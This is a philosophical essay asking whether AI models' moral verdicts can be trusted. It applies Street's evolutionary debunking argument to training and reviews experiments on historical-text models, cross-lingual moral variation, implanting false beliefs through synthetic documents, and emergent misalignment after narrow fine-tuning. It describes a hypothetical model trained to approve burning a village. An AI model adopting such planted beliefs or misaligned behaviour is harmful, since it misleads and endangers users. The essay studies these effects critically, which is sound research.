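Suppose a government hires only raters who think obeying the authorities matters more than anything else, and a company trains a model on their approval. When a soldier asks whether to carry out an order to burn a village, these raters prefer "yes" in 95 per cent of comparisons. If the original model answered "yes" once in a thousand times and β is 0.2, the training formula multiplies the odds of that answer by about 2.5 million, so the trained model says "yes" more than 99.9 per cent of the time. Whatever the model had learnt from human writing about massacres now has almost no effect on its answer.

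We then tell the model how it arrived at its verdicts, and it defends them with a third-factor explanation. It can give a counterpart to each step in the realist's reply to Street.

| Step | Human realist | Model trained by these raters |
|---|---|---|
| Moral assumption | Survival is usually good | Obedience is usually good |
| What the process favoured | Beliefs that lead people to do what helps them survive | Verdicts that tell people to obey |
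| Why the beliefs are true | They recommend something good | They recommend something good |
| Why this is no fluke | Natural selection always favours survival and reproduction | The government would never hire other raters |
| If the assumption is false | Many of our values are mistaken in any case | Most of the model's verdicts are mistaken in any case |

This case doesn't have the gap that the duel had. The raters approve of the verdicts because of what the verdicts recommend, so if obedience were good, that would explain why the verdicts are true. The last row adapts Skarsaune's argument by cases, and both halves hold for the model. If obedience is usually good, training has led the model towards the truth, and if it isn't, the model's verdicts were never going to be right.

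Hardly anyone would find this reassuring. Skarsaune's argument by cases shows that the accuracy of a set of verdicts depends on an assumption, but not how likely that assumption is. Suppose an assessor thinks 90 per cent of the verdicts would be right if the assumption were true and 30 per cent if it were false. If she is 99 per cent sure of the assumption, as she might be about pain, she should expect about 89 per cent of the verdicts to be right. If she gives it a 5 per cent chance, as she might for obedience, she should expect 33 per cent. The explanation has the same form in both cases, so the form can't account for the difference.

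A realist can't justify accepting her own reply and rejecting the model's by pointing out that the government could easily have hired different raters. If the government's constitution and secret police ensured that it would never hire anyone else, the model's verdicts would be as stable as ours, and we would still distrust them. In the case of Jack and the Martians, too, the stability of Jack's belief didn't make it any better.

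Conflict with other beliefs is a better ground for rejecting the model's reply. A model trained on human writing has learnt from accounts of atrocities, survivors' testimony and the reasoning of courts that refused to accept orders as an excuse. If it still uses this material when it reflects, it will find much that counts against its assumption about obedience, but nothing comparable against the assumption that pain is usually bad. This difference depends on how thoroughly the model was trained to favour obedience. A model that had lost everything it once learnt about victims could have consistent opinions that all favoured obedience.

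The best ground for distinguishing the two cases may be how people come to believe that pain is bad. They have felt pain, and how it feels seems to help explain why they think it bad. Nothing about obedience plays a similar part in the model's training, because the government selected raters for an opinion they already held. Naturalist realists can use this difference because they think moral facts are natural facts that can influence our beliefs. They would say that the badness of pain consists in something about the experience and is part of what causes us to believe that pain is bad. Enoch can't say this, because he thinks moral truths have no causal influence. So the realists who can best explain the difference are those who think moral facts help explain our beliefs, as Korman and Locke recommend.

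Some realists might accept that the two cases look the same from the inside but deny that this matters. Andrew Moon has defended third-factor replies under certain conditions. Klenk (2017), in *Can Moral Realists Deflect Defeat Due to Evolutionary Explanations of Morality?*, argues that Moon's version works only if we accept externalism about defeaters, which is roughly the view that whether a belief is defeated can depend on facts the believer has no way of checking. An externalist could say that learning about natural selection leaves our belief about pain undefeated because natural selection did in fact lead us to the truth, while learning about the raters defeats the model's belief because the raters did not lead it to the truth. This gives the verdict most of us want, but the model could describe its own situation in the same words, so externalism allows realists to be justified but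 doesn't help them show this to a doubter.

### The model's defence and the assessor's

A third-factor reply relies on a moral assumption, so it matters who gives the reply. A model's statement that obedience is good repeats a view it got from training, and raters with the opposite view would have trained it to state the opposite. An assessor who thought there was a 5 per cent chance that obedience is good before the model defended itself should think the same afterwards. A model's statement that pain is bad doesn't vindicate its training either, even if Skarsaune is right and the statement is true.

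A human assessor is better placed than the model to defend its verdicts with a third-factor explanation, because her belief that pain is bad did not come from the training she is assessing. She can reason that pain makes burns bad, that it also led people to write about how bad burns are, and that the model learnt from this writing. Using her belief to support the model's verdicts is not bootstrapping, just as checking a fuel gauge with a dipstick is not. A debunker can still ask how the assessor knows that pain is bad, but that is Street's original challenge to human beings, and the model adds nothing to it. The assessor can also reject the obedient model because she knows that people have suffered when others followed orders.

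An assessor can lose her independence. A citizen who went to school under the government that hired the raters might share their view of obedience and use it to certify the model. An assessor who has taken moral advice from chatbots for years may be using beliefs that came from the same kind of training. Two assessors who start from opposite assumptions can each build a harmonious explanation for the model they prefer. They will have to settle their disagreement by arguing about obedience itself, including what happens to people who live under such a government.

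Like the model, a person defending her values against Street has no outside assessor whose moral beliefs escaped natural selection. But the obedient model's assessor has evidence that the model's training went wrong, because its verdicts recommend burning villages. Nobody has yet produced comparable evidence against the belief that pain is bad.

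## Do the other realist replies, and the anti-realist way out, carry over?

Realists who think moral facts help to explain our moral beliefs don't need a third factor. They can return to the tracking account that Street rejected, provided they can say what moral facts are and how natural selection could have responded to them.

### Wrongness as a natural fact

David Copp (2008), in *Darwinian Skepticism About Moral Realism*, holds that, roughly, a moral code is correct for a society if accepting it would best help that society meet its needs, such as the need for peaceful cooperation. Our ancestors did better when they could live and work together, so Copp thinks natural selection would have pushed them towards beliefs that match the correct code, though only approximately. Artiga, in *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality*, doubts that this answers Street, who already agrees that our values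 fit what natural selection would favour and asks why they should also fit the truth.

Artiga instead defends tracking by denying that it competes with the adaptive link account. When fine hairs at a cricket's rear sense moving air, a nerve cell fires and the cricket runs the other way. Natural selection preserved this mechanism because the cell fired often enough when a predator was near, and because the cricket then fled. An accurate alarm would have been useless to a cricket that stayed put, and fleeing at random would have been little better. Artiga concludes that we need both truth and useful behaviour to explain any evolved system of representation. Moral beliefs that evolved because they led to useful behaviour may therefore also have evolved partly because they were true.

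This shows that the two accounts can be compatible, but the tracking account is easier to defend for the cricket than for moral beliefs. We can't explain why running away helped the cricket without mentioning the predator. We can explain why returning favours helped by mentioning partners who remembered and repaid them, and the rightness of returning favours is part of this explanation only if it consists in some such fact. Artiga says he isn't trying to prove that moral facts exist. He also argues that Street can't fault the tracking account for positing moral facts, because her dilemma already assumes realism. But someone can assume that moral facts exist without accepting the tracking account's further claim that they influenced natural selection.

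Street asks naturalists how they know which natural fact wrongness is. Suppose it is damage to cooperation, and that creatures with other values would have applied their moral words to something else, such as dishonour to a family. The naturalist David Brink says that moral theory should choose between such proposals. We start from the judgements we are surest of, such as that Hitler was depraved, and look for the natural property that fits them best. But natural selection influenced those judgements, so the dilemma applies again to our beliefs about which natural fact wrongness is. Either selection had no relation to the truth about this, or it helped our ancestors grasp that truth. Street finds it even harder to see how grasping something so abstract would have helped anyone survive.

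A naturalist could answer that nobody needed to grasp it. People used the word "water" for H2O long before chemistry, because they were responding to H2O. Perhaps "wrong" likewise refers to whatever natural fact regulates our use of it. Street replies that the other creatures' word would then refer to dishonour, so the two sides would be talking about different things and neither would be mistaken. Such a view isn't realist in her sense. Naturalists can accept her reply and keep their theory if they give up the claim that creatures with different values are missing something.

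The same difficulty arises when a model learns from text full of reports of harm. Suppose engineers train one model on the writings of people who call damage to cooperation wrong, and another on the writings of people who reserve the word for dishonour. Both collections report who cheated whom and who suffered. Both models will learn to represent the damage, because doing so helps them predict grief and revenge, but only one will connect it with the word "wrong". So a model learns what wrongness is from how people use the word, not from the reports of harm, and Street's original question is whether people use the word correctly.

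Artiga mentions that learning, like natural selection, can give states their function, which suggests how to apply his account to training. Suppose a model is trained on 100 passages about damage to cooperation, in which writers condemn the act in 80 and excuse it in 20 because the victims are outsiders. If the model detects only the damage, its best prediction is a 0.8 probability of condemnation, for an average loss of 0.50. If it also learns whom these writers treat as outsiders, its loss falls almost to zero. The feature that training favours for predicting verdicts therefore indicates what the writers condemn, including their unfair exceptions. The model may keep a separate feature for damage, and if Copp is right about morality, that feature tracks something close to wrongness. But a researcher would have to accept Copp's theory before calling it the model's moral feature.

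### Realism without tracking

T. M. Scanlon thinks realists never needed natural selection, or anything else, to put us in causal contact with moral truth. On his view, each subject has its own standards of truth, so physics requires evidence about causes, while claims about reasons for action need only survive careful reasoning about reasons. *Reason monolithism* (2023) agrees that this realism avoids the tracking account and so escapes Street's dilemma as she stated it. But it argues that Scanlon has to assume the faculty of reason could take only one form, and that this is just as doubtful scientifically.

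Scanlon might need that assumption because careful reasoners could have other starting points. Street's lion-like people could reason about which cubs to kill, test their judgements against one another and correct their inconsistencies. If careful reasoning about reasons is enough for truth, their conclusions seem as good as ours. If only our kind of reasoning counts, Scanlon must explain why evolution produced the right kind.

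Language models learnt to argue from human writing, so they don't settle whether reason could have taken another form. If a model weighs reasons as we do, its agreement with us has the same source as our views. But models show how easily the reasoning can change while its outward form stays the same. The obedient model from the previous section can cite reasons, notice inconsistencies and withdraw a claim that conflicts with its principles, all in support of burning a village. Scanlon can say that it reasons badly because it gives too little weight to the victims. That seems correct, but it is a moral judgement, and someone who shares the model's principles will reject it.

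So the reply carries over only if human standards of moral reasoning are the right ones. A model that has mastered them can then reach moral truth by applying them, without further contact with moral facts. Training on human text may give it those standards, and approval training may weaken them. Neither kind of training gives us any reason to think the standards are right.

### Truths that come with the concept

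In *The Moral Fixed Points*, Terence Cuneo and Russ Shafer-Landau (2014) claim that some moral truths, which they call fixed points, are conceptual truths. One example is that, for beings like us, there is something wrong with humiliating others simply for pleasure. They hold that a code without such principles would not be a moral code, and that someone who sincerely denied them would show an imperfect grasp of moral concepts. If they are right, it doesn't matter much how natural selection gave us our moral concepts, because anyone who has these concepts and reflects on them can know the fixed points, just as anyone with the concept of a bachelor can know that bachelors are unmarried.

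This realist reply seems to carry over to models most easily, because we learn much of a concept from how people use the word. A model can learn that bachelors are unmarried without meeting any. Likewise, it could learn that humiliating people for fun is wrong without detecting wrongness, if that truth is part of what "wrong" means.

A sceptic may deny that a model has concepts. But the argument that training makes talk of a model's beliefs unnecessary doesn't show that the model has failed to master the word "wrong", and may even presuppose that it has mastered it. Grzankowski and colleagues also discuss exclusion arguments, which hold that a model can't have mental states because of how it works, for instance because only a system with a body can feel pain. Such an argument may show that the model lacks a feeling, but the model could still know the fixed points, much as someone blind from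 birth can know that scarlet is a shade of red. Even if the model knows nothing, a user who understands the word "humiliate" can still check the claim for herself.

The reply covers very few of the questions people ask models, though. It applies to claims such as that humiliating people for fun is wrong, which people rarely need advice about. People who disagree about whether you should report a colleague, or whether eating meat is wrong, seem to understand the words equally well, so the answers don't follow from what the words mean.

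A conceptual truth also doesn't guarantee that anything falls under the concept. It may be part of the concept of a witch that witches can do magic, but it doesn't follow that there are any witches. Error theorists, who think all claims that acts are wrong are false, can accept that anything deserving the name of morality would forbid humiliating people for fun, but deny that anything has the authority that morality is supposed to have. Street's worry also returns as a question about which concepts to use. The lion-like people might have a concept "shwrong", with its own fixed points that permit killing cubs. A model trained on their writings would master that concept as thoroughly as a model trained on ours has mastered "wrong". Cuneo and Shafer-Landau can say that the lion-like people aren't talking about morality. Street would ask why we have reason to live by our concept when they live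 by theirs.

### Reasoning that outgrows its origins

William FitzPatrick and Derek Parfit put more weight on what people do with their moral concepts after acquiring them. FitzPatrick (2015), in *Debunking Evolutionary Debunking of Ethical Realism*, argues that evolutionary biology has not shown that natural selection explains the content of our considered moral beliefs. He suggests that we may hold many of them because we have seen the reasons that make them true, as we do in philosophy and mathematics. Parfit thinks that natural selection gave us an ability to respond to reasons, and that this ability could lead us to reasons that never helped our ancestors. Debunkers accept that natural selection influenced our moral beliefs only indirectly, a point that *Can rational reflection save moral knowledge from debunking* repeats, and this gives the reply some support.

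Paul Boghossian suggested to Street a comparison that fits this reply. When wind and tides push a boat off course, a sailor can correct for them with a compass and some steering. Street argues that moral reflection has no such compass, because the tools we reflect with are themselves contaminated.

An experiment by researchers at Google DeepMind comes close to this kind of reflection, with no outside tools. *Consistency Is Not Validity* explains that they started with Gemma-4 E4B, a small language model. A larger model searched four nineteenth-century novels for conflicts between two duties, and a logic program checked that a character could fulfil either duty but not both, given the larger model's description of the conflict. Of 185 candidates, 156 passed. The researchers paired each dilemma with each of five ethical theories, such as utilitarianism and virtue ethics, to make 780 prompts.

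For each prompt, the small model wrote eight answers, arguing from the assigned theory. It then judged all 28 pairs of answers, each in both orders. Training rewarded answers that won more of these comparisons and penalised length. On pairs of arguments that people had already rated, when the model made the same choice in both orders, it picked the one people preferred 78.5 per cent of the time, compared with 80.4 per cent for a much larger model.

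The researchers then tried the trained model on moral tests that had played no part in the training.

| What the model did | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Changed its verdict on an ambiguous dilemma when the options swapped places | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Gave indirect advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Took the narrator's side, whichever party told the story | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepted the way the user had framed the problem | 5.2% | 7.5% |
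| Chose the right moral for a fable from five options | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The training made the model more decisive and halved the effect of the order of the options, but its verdicts were no better. Most importantly for reflection, it sided with whoever told the story nearly as often as before. Such a model gives opposite verdicts on the same quarrel depending on who tells it, and reflection on one's own opinions is supposed to remove this kind of inconsistency. The model also became a less consistent judge of the human-rated pairs. Its preference depended on the order of presentation 29.9 per cent of the time before training and 38.5 per cent afterwards.

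More deliberation didn't help much. The researchers normally let the reward adjust only the model's visible answers, not the reasoning it writes first. When they let it adjust both, the model reasoned at greater length on everyday advice questions, but it accepted the user's framing 5.8 percentage points more often than the first trained model and took the narrator's side 3.7 points more often. Its results on the fables worsened less. Putting four chosen examples in the prompt, with no training, had mixed effects. The original model then took the narrator's side only 26.8 per cent of the time, but it accepted the user's framing of 29.0 per cent of the posts. The researchers suggest that a model under pressure to reach a verdict will take the most readily available premise, which is the one in the prompt.

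The results are what we would expect if Street is right that our tools for reflection are contaminated, but they are weak evidence against FitzPatrick and Parfit. The researchers trained one small model, once per version, and no version learnt from a fixed outside judge, so they could not tell whether judging itself was the cause. Choosing the moral of a fable also tests reading as much as ethics. The model argued for theories the researchers had assigned, and nothing rewarded it for changing its position. People who reflect, by contrast, argue with others who have different interests and sometimes meet the victims of their own principles.

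This difference suggests that the reflection reply works for a trained system only if something its existing opinions don't control can check its reasoning. Arguing better by its own standards isn't enough. Realists think people have such a check in their ability to see moral reasons. Training may have passed on some of that ability, since human writing contains the results of centuries of moral argument. But while natural selection only biased our judgements, training can change the reasoning itself, so a bad reward can damage the system's ability to correct its opinions as well as the opinions themselves.

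### If moral truth depends on attitudes

Street escapes her own dilemma by holding, as constructivists do, that the truth about your reasons depends on what you would judge once you had brought your judgements into balance. On this view, natural selection helped to supply the judgements that determine that truth, so it is no coincidence that breaking a bone is bad and that natural selection led us to think so.

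An opponent might say that Street also relied on contaminated values to reach this conclusion. She replies in a note that an alien with completely different values could accept constructivism for the same reasons, including the Darwinian dilemma. But the alien would have to share our standards for what to believe, and she thinks the dilemma may extend to those. A language model that endorsed constructivism could not take the alien's place, because it learnt both the arguments and its values from human writing.

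How constructivism applies to a model depends on whose attitudes count. If the model has values of its own, they determine what *it* has reason to do. The obedient model would then be right that it has reason to obey, provided it would still value obedience on reflection. In that case its training could not have misled it about this reason, because its own values create the reason. But the soldier asked what *he* should do, which depends on his values, so the model's "yes" is false if he would reject the order after reflecting on what he cares about. If the model has no values, nothing is good or bad from its point of view, and its verdicts can only be about other people. Street writes that nothing was valuable before living things began to value, and someone who doubts that a network values anything will say that training it created no new value.

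The hardest case for constructivists is a soldier with consistent values who would still choose to burn the village. Constructivists have to say that the soldier has no reason of his own to refuse, though others may have reasons to stop him. Many realists think that escaping the dilemma doesn't justify accepting this conclusion.

For less extreme cases, constructivism removes much of the force of step 2 of the transposed argument. Training rewards a model for capturing human attitudes, and on this view human attitudes are what make moral claims true. But the training text mostly records what millions of people thought when they wrote, not what the person asking would think after reflection. Street discusses Peter Railton's view that a person's own good is whatever she would want herself to want if she were fully informed. Suppose that for Ann this includes a long life until her values change.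 A model that knows most people want to live long has good evidence about Ann before the change and misleading evidence after it. To advise her well, it has to find out what she cares about.

That still leaves a use for a moral adviser. *Making Metaethics Work for AI* (Klincewicz and Frank 2018) argues that designing an adviser on realist assumptions brings greater risks, but that anti-realism undermines the motive for building one. Even if Ann's own values settle what she should do, though, a machine could still teach her something, because she may not know what follows from her values, or may hold them partly because of a factual mistake. An adviser that helped her work this out would be useful, provided it didn't simply accept her framing of the problem, which the Gemma model did more often after training.

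Lu worries that a future system far more intelligent than people might find it convenient to adopt a more radical anti-realism about human ethics. If it became an error theorist, it would probably reject everything people told it about morality, and might urge them to give up moral language. If it decided that moral statements only express emotions, it would treat them as neither true nor false. A constructivist system could not justify ignoring people in these ways, because on its view their considered values determine what is true for them. Even if it agreed with Street about evolution, its own theory would require it to listen when someone said she had been wronged, though whether it cared would depend on its own values.

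Constructivism doesn't make anyone's values immune to debunking either. Dale and Saad count evolutionary debunking arguments among the best empirically motivated arguments for changing our values, and a constructivist can accept some of them, because people can reflect on where their values came from. Someone who cares about judging fairly may drop her suspicion of outsiders when she learns that it began as a tribal reflex, and on Street's view she would then have discovered that the suspicion was a mistake. Such reflection can't discredit all her values at once, because she needs some of them to object to the others. But if she learns that a chatbot told her she was right about her brother because raters like reassuring answers, and she wants to have treated him fairly, her own values give her a reason to think again.

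## Can models trained on different text test the argument's premises?

Street had to imagine people who evolved like lions because nobody can rerun human evolution. But engineers can retrain a language model on different text and compare its moral verdicts with the original's. Part of the transposed argument can therefore be tested by experiment, and researchers have already run several relevant experiments, mostly for other reasons.

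The argument needs three claims about a model's training, and experiments can settle only some of them.

| Claim | How to test it | What the test can settle |
|---|---|---|
| Training text shapes a model's moral verdicts | Add, remove or rewrite documents and train again | Whether the verdicts change |
| Text from other people would have produced other verdicts | Train separate models on text from other periods or languages | How far the verdicts differ, and on which questions |
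| Training is indifferent to moral truth | No direct test | Nothing, unless we already know which verdicts are true |

The claim about text from other people matters for epistemic safety, since a belief is unsafe if we could easily have held a different one. Comparing models trained on different text can't test the claim about indifference, because we would need a moral view of our own to say which model was right, as we do with moral benchmarks.

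### Models that learn from old text

In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) collected 38 gigabytes of text dated between 1221 and 2022. For each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first, they made two models by continuing to train the 8- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 on that century's text. They also wrote 5,104 test questions, such as whether a student who has missed an assignment should invent a family tragedy, and used each model's answers to calculate 19 scores for its moral rules, values and worldview.

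The models' worldviews generally differed more the further apart their centuries were, for instance on whether the origin of the universe shows God's purpose. But their scores on the moral foundations stayed similar across all nine centuries. Qiu and colleagues think this is because some basic parts of morality have been relatively stable through history.

The experiment can't show that, because every model began as Llama 3, which had already learnt from modern text. The researchers also used another modern model, Mistral-7B, to clean the old documents and put them into modern English. They compared models by cosine similarity, which tends to be high whenever all the scores are positive, as probabilities are. A model that scored 0.9 for care and 0.5 for authority would have a similarity of 0.85 with one that scored 0.5 for care and 0.9 for authority. Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that their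 models seem to have a limited ability to reflect historical values.

A model trained from the start only on old text has no modern opinions to carry over. In *A Language Model from 1913*, Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) trained TypewriterLM, a 7.24-billion-parameter model, on 54 billion tokens (words and word fragments) of English from 1700 to 1913. They mention several other such models, including Ranke-4B, a family from the History LLMs project of 2025 that was trained on 80 billion tokens and has cut-off years between 1913 and 1946. To test whether such cut-offs hold, Luo and colleagues measured the loss (prediction error) on descriptions of 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. The historical models had higher loss on events after their cut-offs, while the loss of a modern model, Llama 3.1 8B, stayed comparatively flat, so the historical models' knowledge of events does depend on their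 training text.

Keeping later text out of the training data is difficult. Broadstreet's *History LLMs* calls for carefully dated text, an enforced cut-off and systematic tests for anachronism. The talkie model has 13 billion parameters and was trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931. According to *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026), it has still picked up some details of the Second World War and the division of Germany. Old documents can carry wrong dates or modern footnotes, and the filter missed some of these. Chat training introduced more modern influence. The researchers began with etiquette manuals, letter-writing guides and other old reference books, but then used Claude Sonnet 4.6 to judge talkie's answers, which they accept made its behaviour anachronistic. A moral test should therefore use the version from before chat training.

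Levine and colleagues also trained a "modern twin" of talkie on web text, with the same architecture and the same amount of computing. Their model page, talkie-lm's *talkie 13b*, offers the twin for controlled comparisons. But the two models' training texts differ in more than date. The old text came from books, newspapers, patents and court cases, and was transcribed by scanning software that makes many mistakes. In one of the team's experiments, a model trained on uncorrected scans reached only 30 per cent of the performance of a model trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. If talkie and its twin gave different moral verdicts, any of these differences might be the cause.

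Direct evidence about the morals of such models is still thin. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) reports on models trained from scratch on Polish text from before 1918. Two of them were given the period phrase "The Jewish question in Galicia", and both continued it as a newspaper column. The smaller model, with 107 million parameters, described a Jewish tavern-keeper who spreads drunkenness, a hostile stereotype of the time. The larger, with 349 million, wrote like a demographer and made up the numbers, setting 700,000 foreign Jews against 82,000 in the whole province. Given a neutral opening, the larger model produced a birth notice that mentioned no ethnic group. *Wieszcz-XIX* treats the hostile column as evidence that the model has learnt its sources without cleaning them up. The column is one sample from a prompt that named the subject, so it shows that a model can learn a prejudice from its text,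 but not how often the prejudice would surface.

In *Time Machine Experiments*, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues (2026) had 240 people talk to either talkie or GPT-5.5 and predict its verdicts on moral questions adapted from old opinion polls, such as whether a married woman should take a paid job when her husband can already support the household. Before and after, participants rated how much people a century ago valued being kind, honest and good. On a seven-point scale, the rating fell from 5.49 to 4.66 among those who talked to talkie, and from 5.54 to 5.39 among those who talked to GPT-5.5. Participants apparently found talkie's morals worse than they had expected of that period, but they were judging by present-day standards. Yakura and colleagues warn that a conversation with talkie doesn't establish what people then believed, and that no available model differs from a historical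 one only in its training cut-off.

*Chronologic* (2026) raises the further doubt that a model of past texts may not capture the minds of the people who wrote them, since the written record is a biased sample of what people did. This is a serious problem for historians but only a minor one for the debunker, whose claim is about what a model learns from its text.

### One model in several languages

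Comparing a model's answers across languages looks like a natural experiment on the sources of its moral judgements. *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) tested 13 open models, with 2 to 70 billion parameters, on parallel moral questions in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. The models' judgements differed substantially between languages. Their answers matched human ones best in English, even when the human answers came from Chinese sources or from speakers of each language. The researchers conclude that changing the language changes a model's judgements without making the underlying moral ideas correspondingly specific to that language's culture. When they traced answers back to training text, they found little direct copying, although the origin of the related documents varied with the language.

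Most tests of this kind change the language of the dilemma and the language of the reasoning together, because a model that reads a dilemma in Chinese usually reasons in Chinese too. Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, separated the two by also asking models to read a dilemma in English and reason in Chinese, or the reverse. Across 13 models, the language of the reasoning accounted for roughly twice as much of the variation in verdicts as the language of the dilemma.

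A user who asks the same question in two languages may therefore get two different verdicts from the same model. This is only indirect evidence that training on different text would have produced different moral judgments. A single model trained on text from many groups can imitate each of them, and a change of language may only change which group it imitates. A proper test would train a separate model on each language. The Polish models are a start, and *Lüshi-1840* (2026) describes another model, for Classical Chinese, with a cut-off of 1840. But these models also differ in period, size and type of text, so a difference between their moral judgments would have many possible causes.

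### Implanting a falsehood

Researchers can also train an existing model on additional documents. In synthetic document fine-tuning, one model writes thousands of news articles, textbook passages and scripts as if a false claim were true, and engineers then train another model to predict them like ordinary training text. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) used 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each for each of five false claims. One was that voters in Kansas accepted an abortion ban, which they actually rejected. To test whether the model had absorbed a claim, the researchers asked it open questions about the claim and had it choose between the true and false versions.

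*Believe It or Not* (2025) found that training instilled the falsehood best when the documents agreed with one another and stated it directly. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference, although replacing technical language with everyday language weakened the effect on some tests. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) compared 25 models, each trained on 10,000 documents about one fact, with a model that had learnt to accept whatever facts its prompt supplied. The model that relied on its prompt gave up its beliefs more easily when someone argued against them.

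These findings support the claim that training text shapes what a model will assert, but they don't count against morality in particular. The models had already read a lot of accurate text, and they still adopted falsehoods about concrete, medicine and elections. If synthetic texts like the ones Seawell and colleagues used to teach compassion for animals can shift a moral verdict about as easily as others shift a belief about concrete, the debunker has shown only that models follow consistent text on any subject.

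The Kansas example also shows that an experiment could easily test the wrong thing. A model may start saying that voters accepted the ban without changing its answer on whether abortion is wrong, because the claim about voters is empirical. To learn how a model treats opinion as evidence for a moral claim, researchers would have to implant reports of approval and bare moral assertions separately, and see which changed its verdicts on new cases.

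### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly on unrelated tasks, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment. Betley and colleagues described this effect after training on insecure code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that after Llama 3.3 70B was trained on risky financial data, its rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 40.7 per cent and its average alignment score fell from 98.7 to 45.2.

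The examples themselves seem to matter less than what they suggest about their author. If researchers present the same insecure code as material for a security course, the broad misbehaviour largely disappears. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) traced the misbehaviour to a small group of directions in the model's activity that existed before the fine-tuning and were common to four unrelated kinds of bad data. Removing this component from the activity throughout fine-tuning cut the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had never had the bad training raised the rate to as much as 45.4 per cent. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activity on the test questions before the narrow training predicted how misaligned its answers would be afterwards.

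Training text clearly shapes moral conduct, but a small set of examples need not supply much moral content. Prediction training had apparently given the model a way of representing bad characters, and fine-tuning on insecure code led it to write like one. The misaligned model may still be able to tell good conduct from bad. In the steering study, adding the original model's honesty direction to the misaligned model raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2 to 79.4 per cent, above the original model's 56.3. A test of whether different text teaches different morals should therefore examine how a model sorts cases, for instance with probes, as well as what it recommends.

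The figures warrant some caution. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work in which scores on the usual measure changed substantially when different judges rated the same answers, and it notes that the measure doesn't distinguish misalignment from a general loss of ability. Researchers still disagree about why such narrow training has such broad effects.

### Which errors prediction training filters out

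Everything so far concerns whether models follow their text. The debunker also needs to know whether anything in training pulls them back towards the truth when the text is wrong. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this for mathematics. He trained models from scratch on text in which each of 5,000 problems appeared twice, once with a correct solution and once with an error. He then measured how much probability a model gave to the correct solution, as a share of what it gave to that solution and all the errors that his program could have generated:

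share = P(correct) / (P(correct) + Σ P(error))

A model that only copied frequencies would score 50 per cent. The score uses the total probability of all errors because comparing the correct answer with one error at a time can be misleading. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.5 and splits the rest evenly among 12 possible errors, each error gets about 0.04. The correct answer is then more probable than any single error, although the model has no preference for truth. Krestnikov withdrew several claims from an earlier version of the paper after finding that such comparisons had produced them.

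| How the errors arose | Correct share, 86 million parameters | Correct share, 3.08 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 59.0% | 56.6% |
| From one false rule, applied consistently | 48.8% | 49.3% |
| From a table of false answers, with a visible digit showing which one to use | not tested | 43.7% |

The larger models answered problems they had not seen in training, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but the pattern is the same. Training moved probability towards the truth when the errors were unpredictable, and gave the truth no advantage when one rule generated them. The slight shortfall below 50 per cent is mostly because the false solutions were shorter. The low figure in the bottom row is harder to interpret, because the model may have been less sure of the arithmetic, and the correct answer still beat the particular error in the text.

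The models preferred a consistent false rule more often when it was more common in the training text. They preferred it in 72 per cent of comparisons when it supplied 60 per cent of the solutions, and in 90 per cent when it supplied 80 per cent. Krestnikov also altered 20,000 Wikipedia paragraphs by replacing names consistently, so that every "France" became "Japan". Models trained on equal parts of the original and the altered text preferred the original only 45.9 to 48.7 per cent of the time. One false rule, which changed only the first multiplication in a derivation, was an exception. Against it, models with 86 million parameters still preferred the correct solution in 55.6 per cent of comparisons. Krestnikov has no explanation for this, and he makes no claims about commercial models, which are far larger.

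Moral errors can resemble either random errors or a consistent rule. When a writer misjudges a case because she is tired, her error is like a random one, and prediction training may reduce her influence a little. A community that excuses every wrong against outsiders is more like the consistent rule, because anyone who knows who the outsiders are can predict its verdicts. Krestnikov's results suggest that prediction training would not correct such a bias.

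They also suggest that the same is true of arithmetic, about which few people are sceptics. The text in the main experiments contained little that could expose the false rule, such as a bill that failed to add up. In one variant, Krestnikov added chained verification to the derivations, and the models' accuracy against the consistent rule improved, although he measured this only with one-to-one comparisons. In ordinary text, false statements about the world usually appear alongside many true ones that conflict with them, and the important question is whether false moral statements do too.

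### A fair comparison of moral and empirical claims

An experiment on this question would change moral and empirical statements in the training text by the same amount, leave the indirect evidence in place, and compare how the resulting models behave. Nobody seems to have run it, so this design is a reconstruction.

One experiment would compare the empirical claim that bleeding a patient doesn't cure a fever with the moral claim that it is wrong to flog a servant for breaking a plate. Researchers would find the passages that directly assert either claim and rewrite four in five of them to assert the opposite, with the same consistency and across the same kinds of writing. They would leave all other text unchanged, including indirect evidence such as hospital records in which patients who were bled died more often, descriptions of flogged servants' wounds, and letters that servants wrote home.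 They would then train one model from scratch on this text and another on the same text without the indirect evidence, to show the effect of the rewritten statements alone.

Let *p* be the probability that the first model gives to the original claim on new questions, and *p*₀ the probability that the second model gives to it. The recovery is then

(*p* − *p*₀) / (1 − *p*₀)

The recovery is 0 if the indirect evidence made no difference and 1 if it fully restored the original belief. Suppose *p*₀ is 0.15 for both claims. If the model that had the hospital records gives 0.66 to the claim about bleeding and 0.19 to the claim about flogging, the recoveries are 0.6 and about 0.05. The empirical belief would have mostly recovered, while the moral belief followed the rewritten text. Rules of etiquette would be a useful control, since we would expect a model to follow the text on those.

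Some of the indirect evidence about flogging describes pain, injury and fear, and some describes how people reacted, such as neighbours who stopped visiting the master. Because the reactions show what people thought of the act, a model could recover the old verdict from them just by learning people's opinions. One version of the text should therefore keep the reactions, and another should keep only the descriptions of pain, injury and fear.

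| Version of the text | Tracking account, if wrongness is something like suffering | Rival account, on which training rewards only the prediction of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Empirical claim, records kept | Recovers | Recovers |
| Moral claim, injuries and reactions kept | Recovers | Recovers partly, because reactions reveal opinion |
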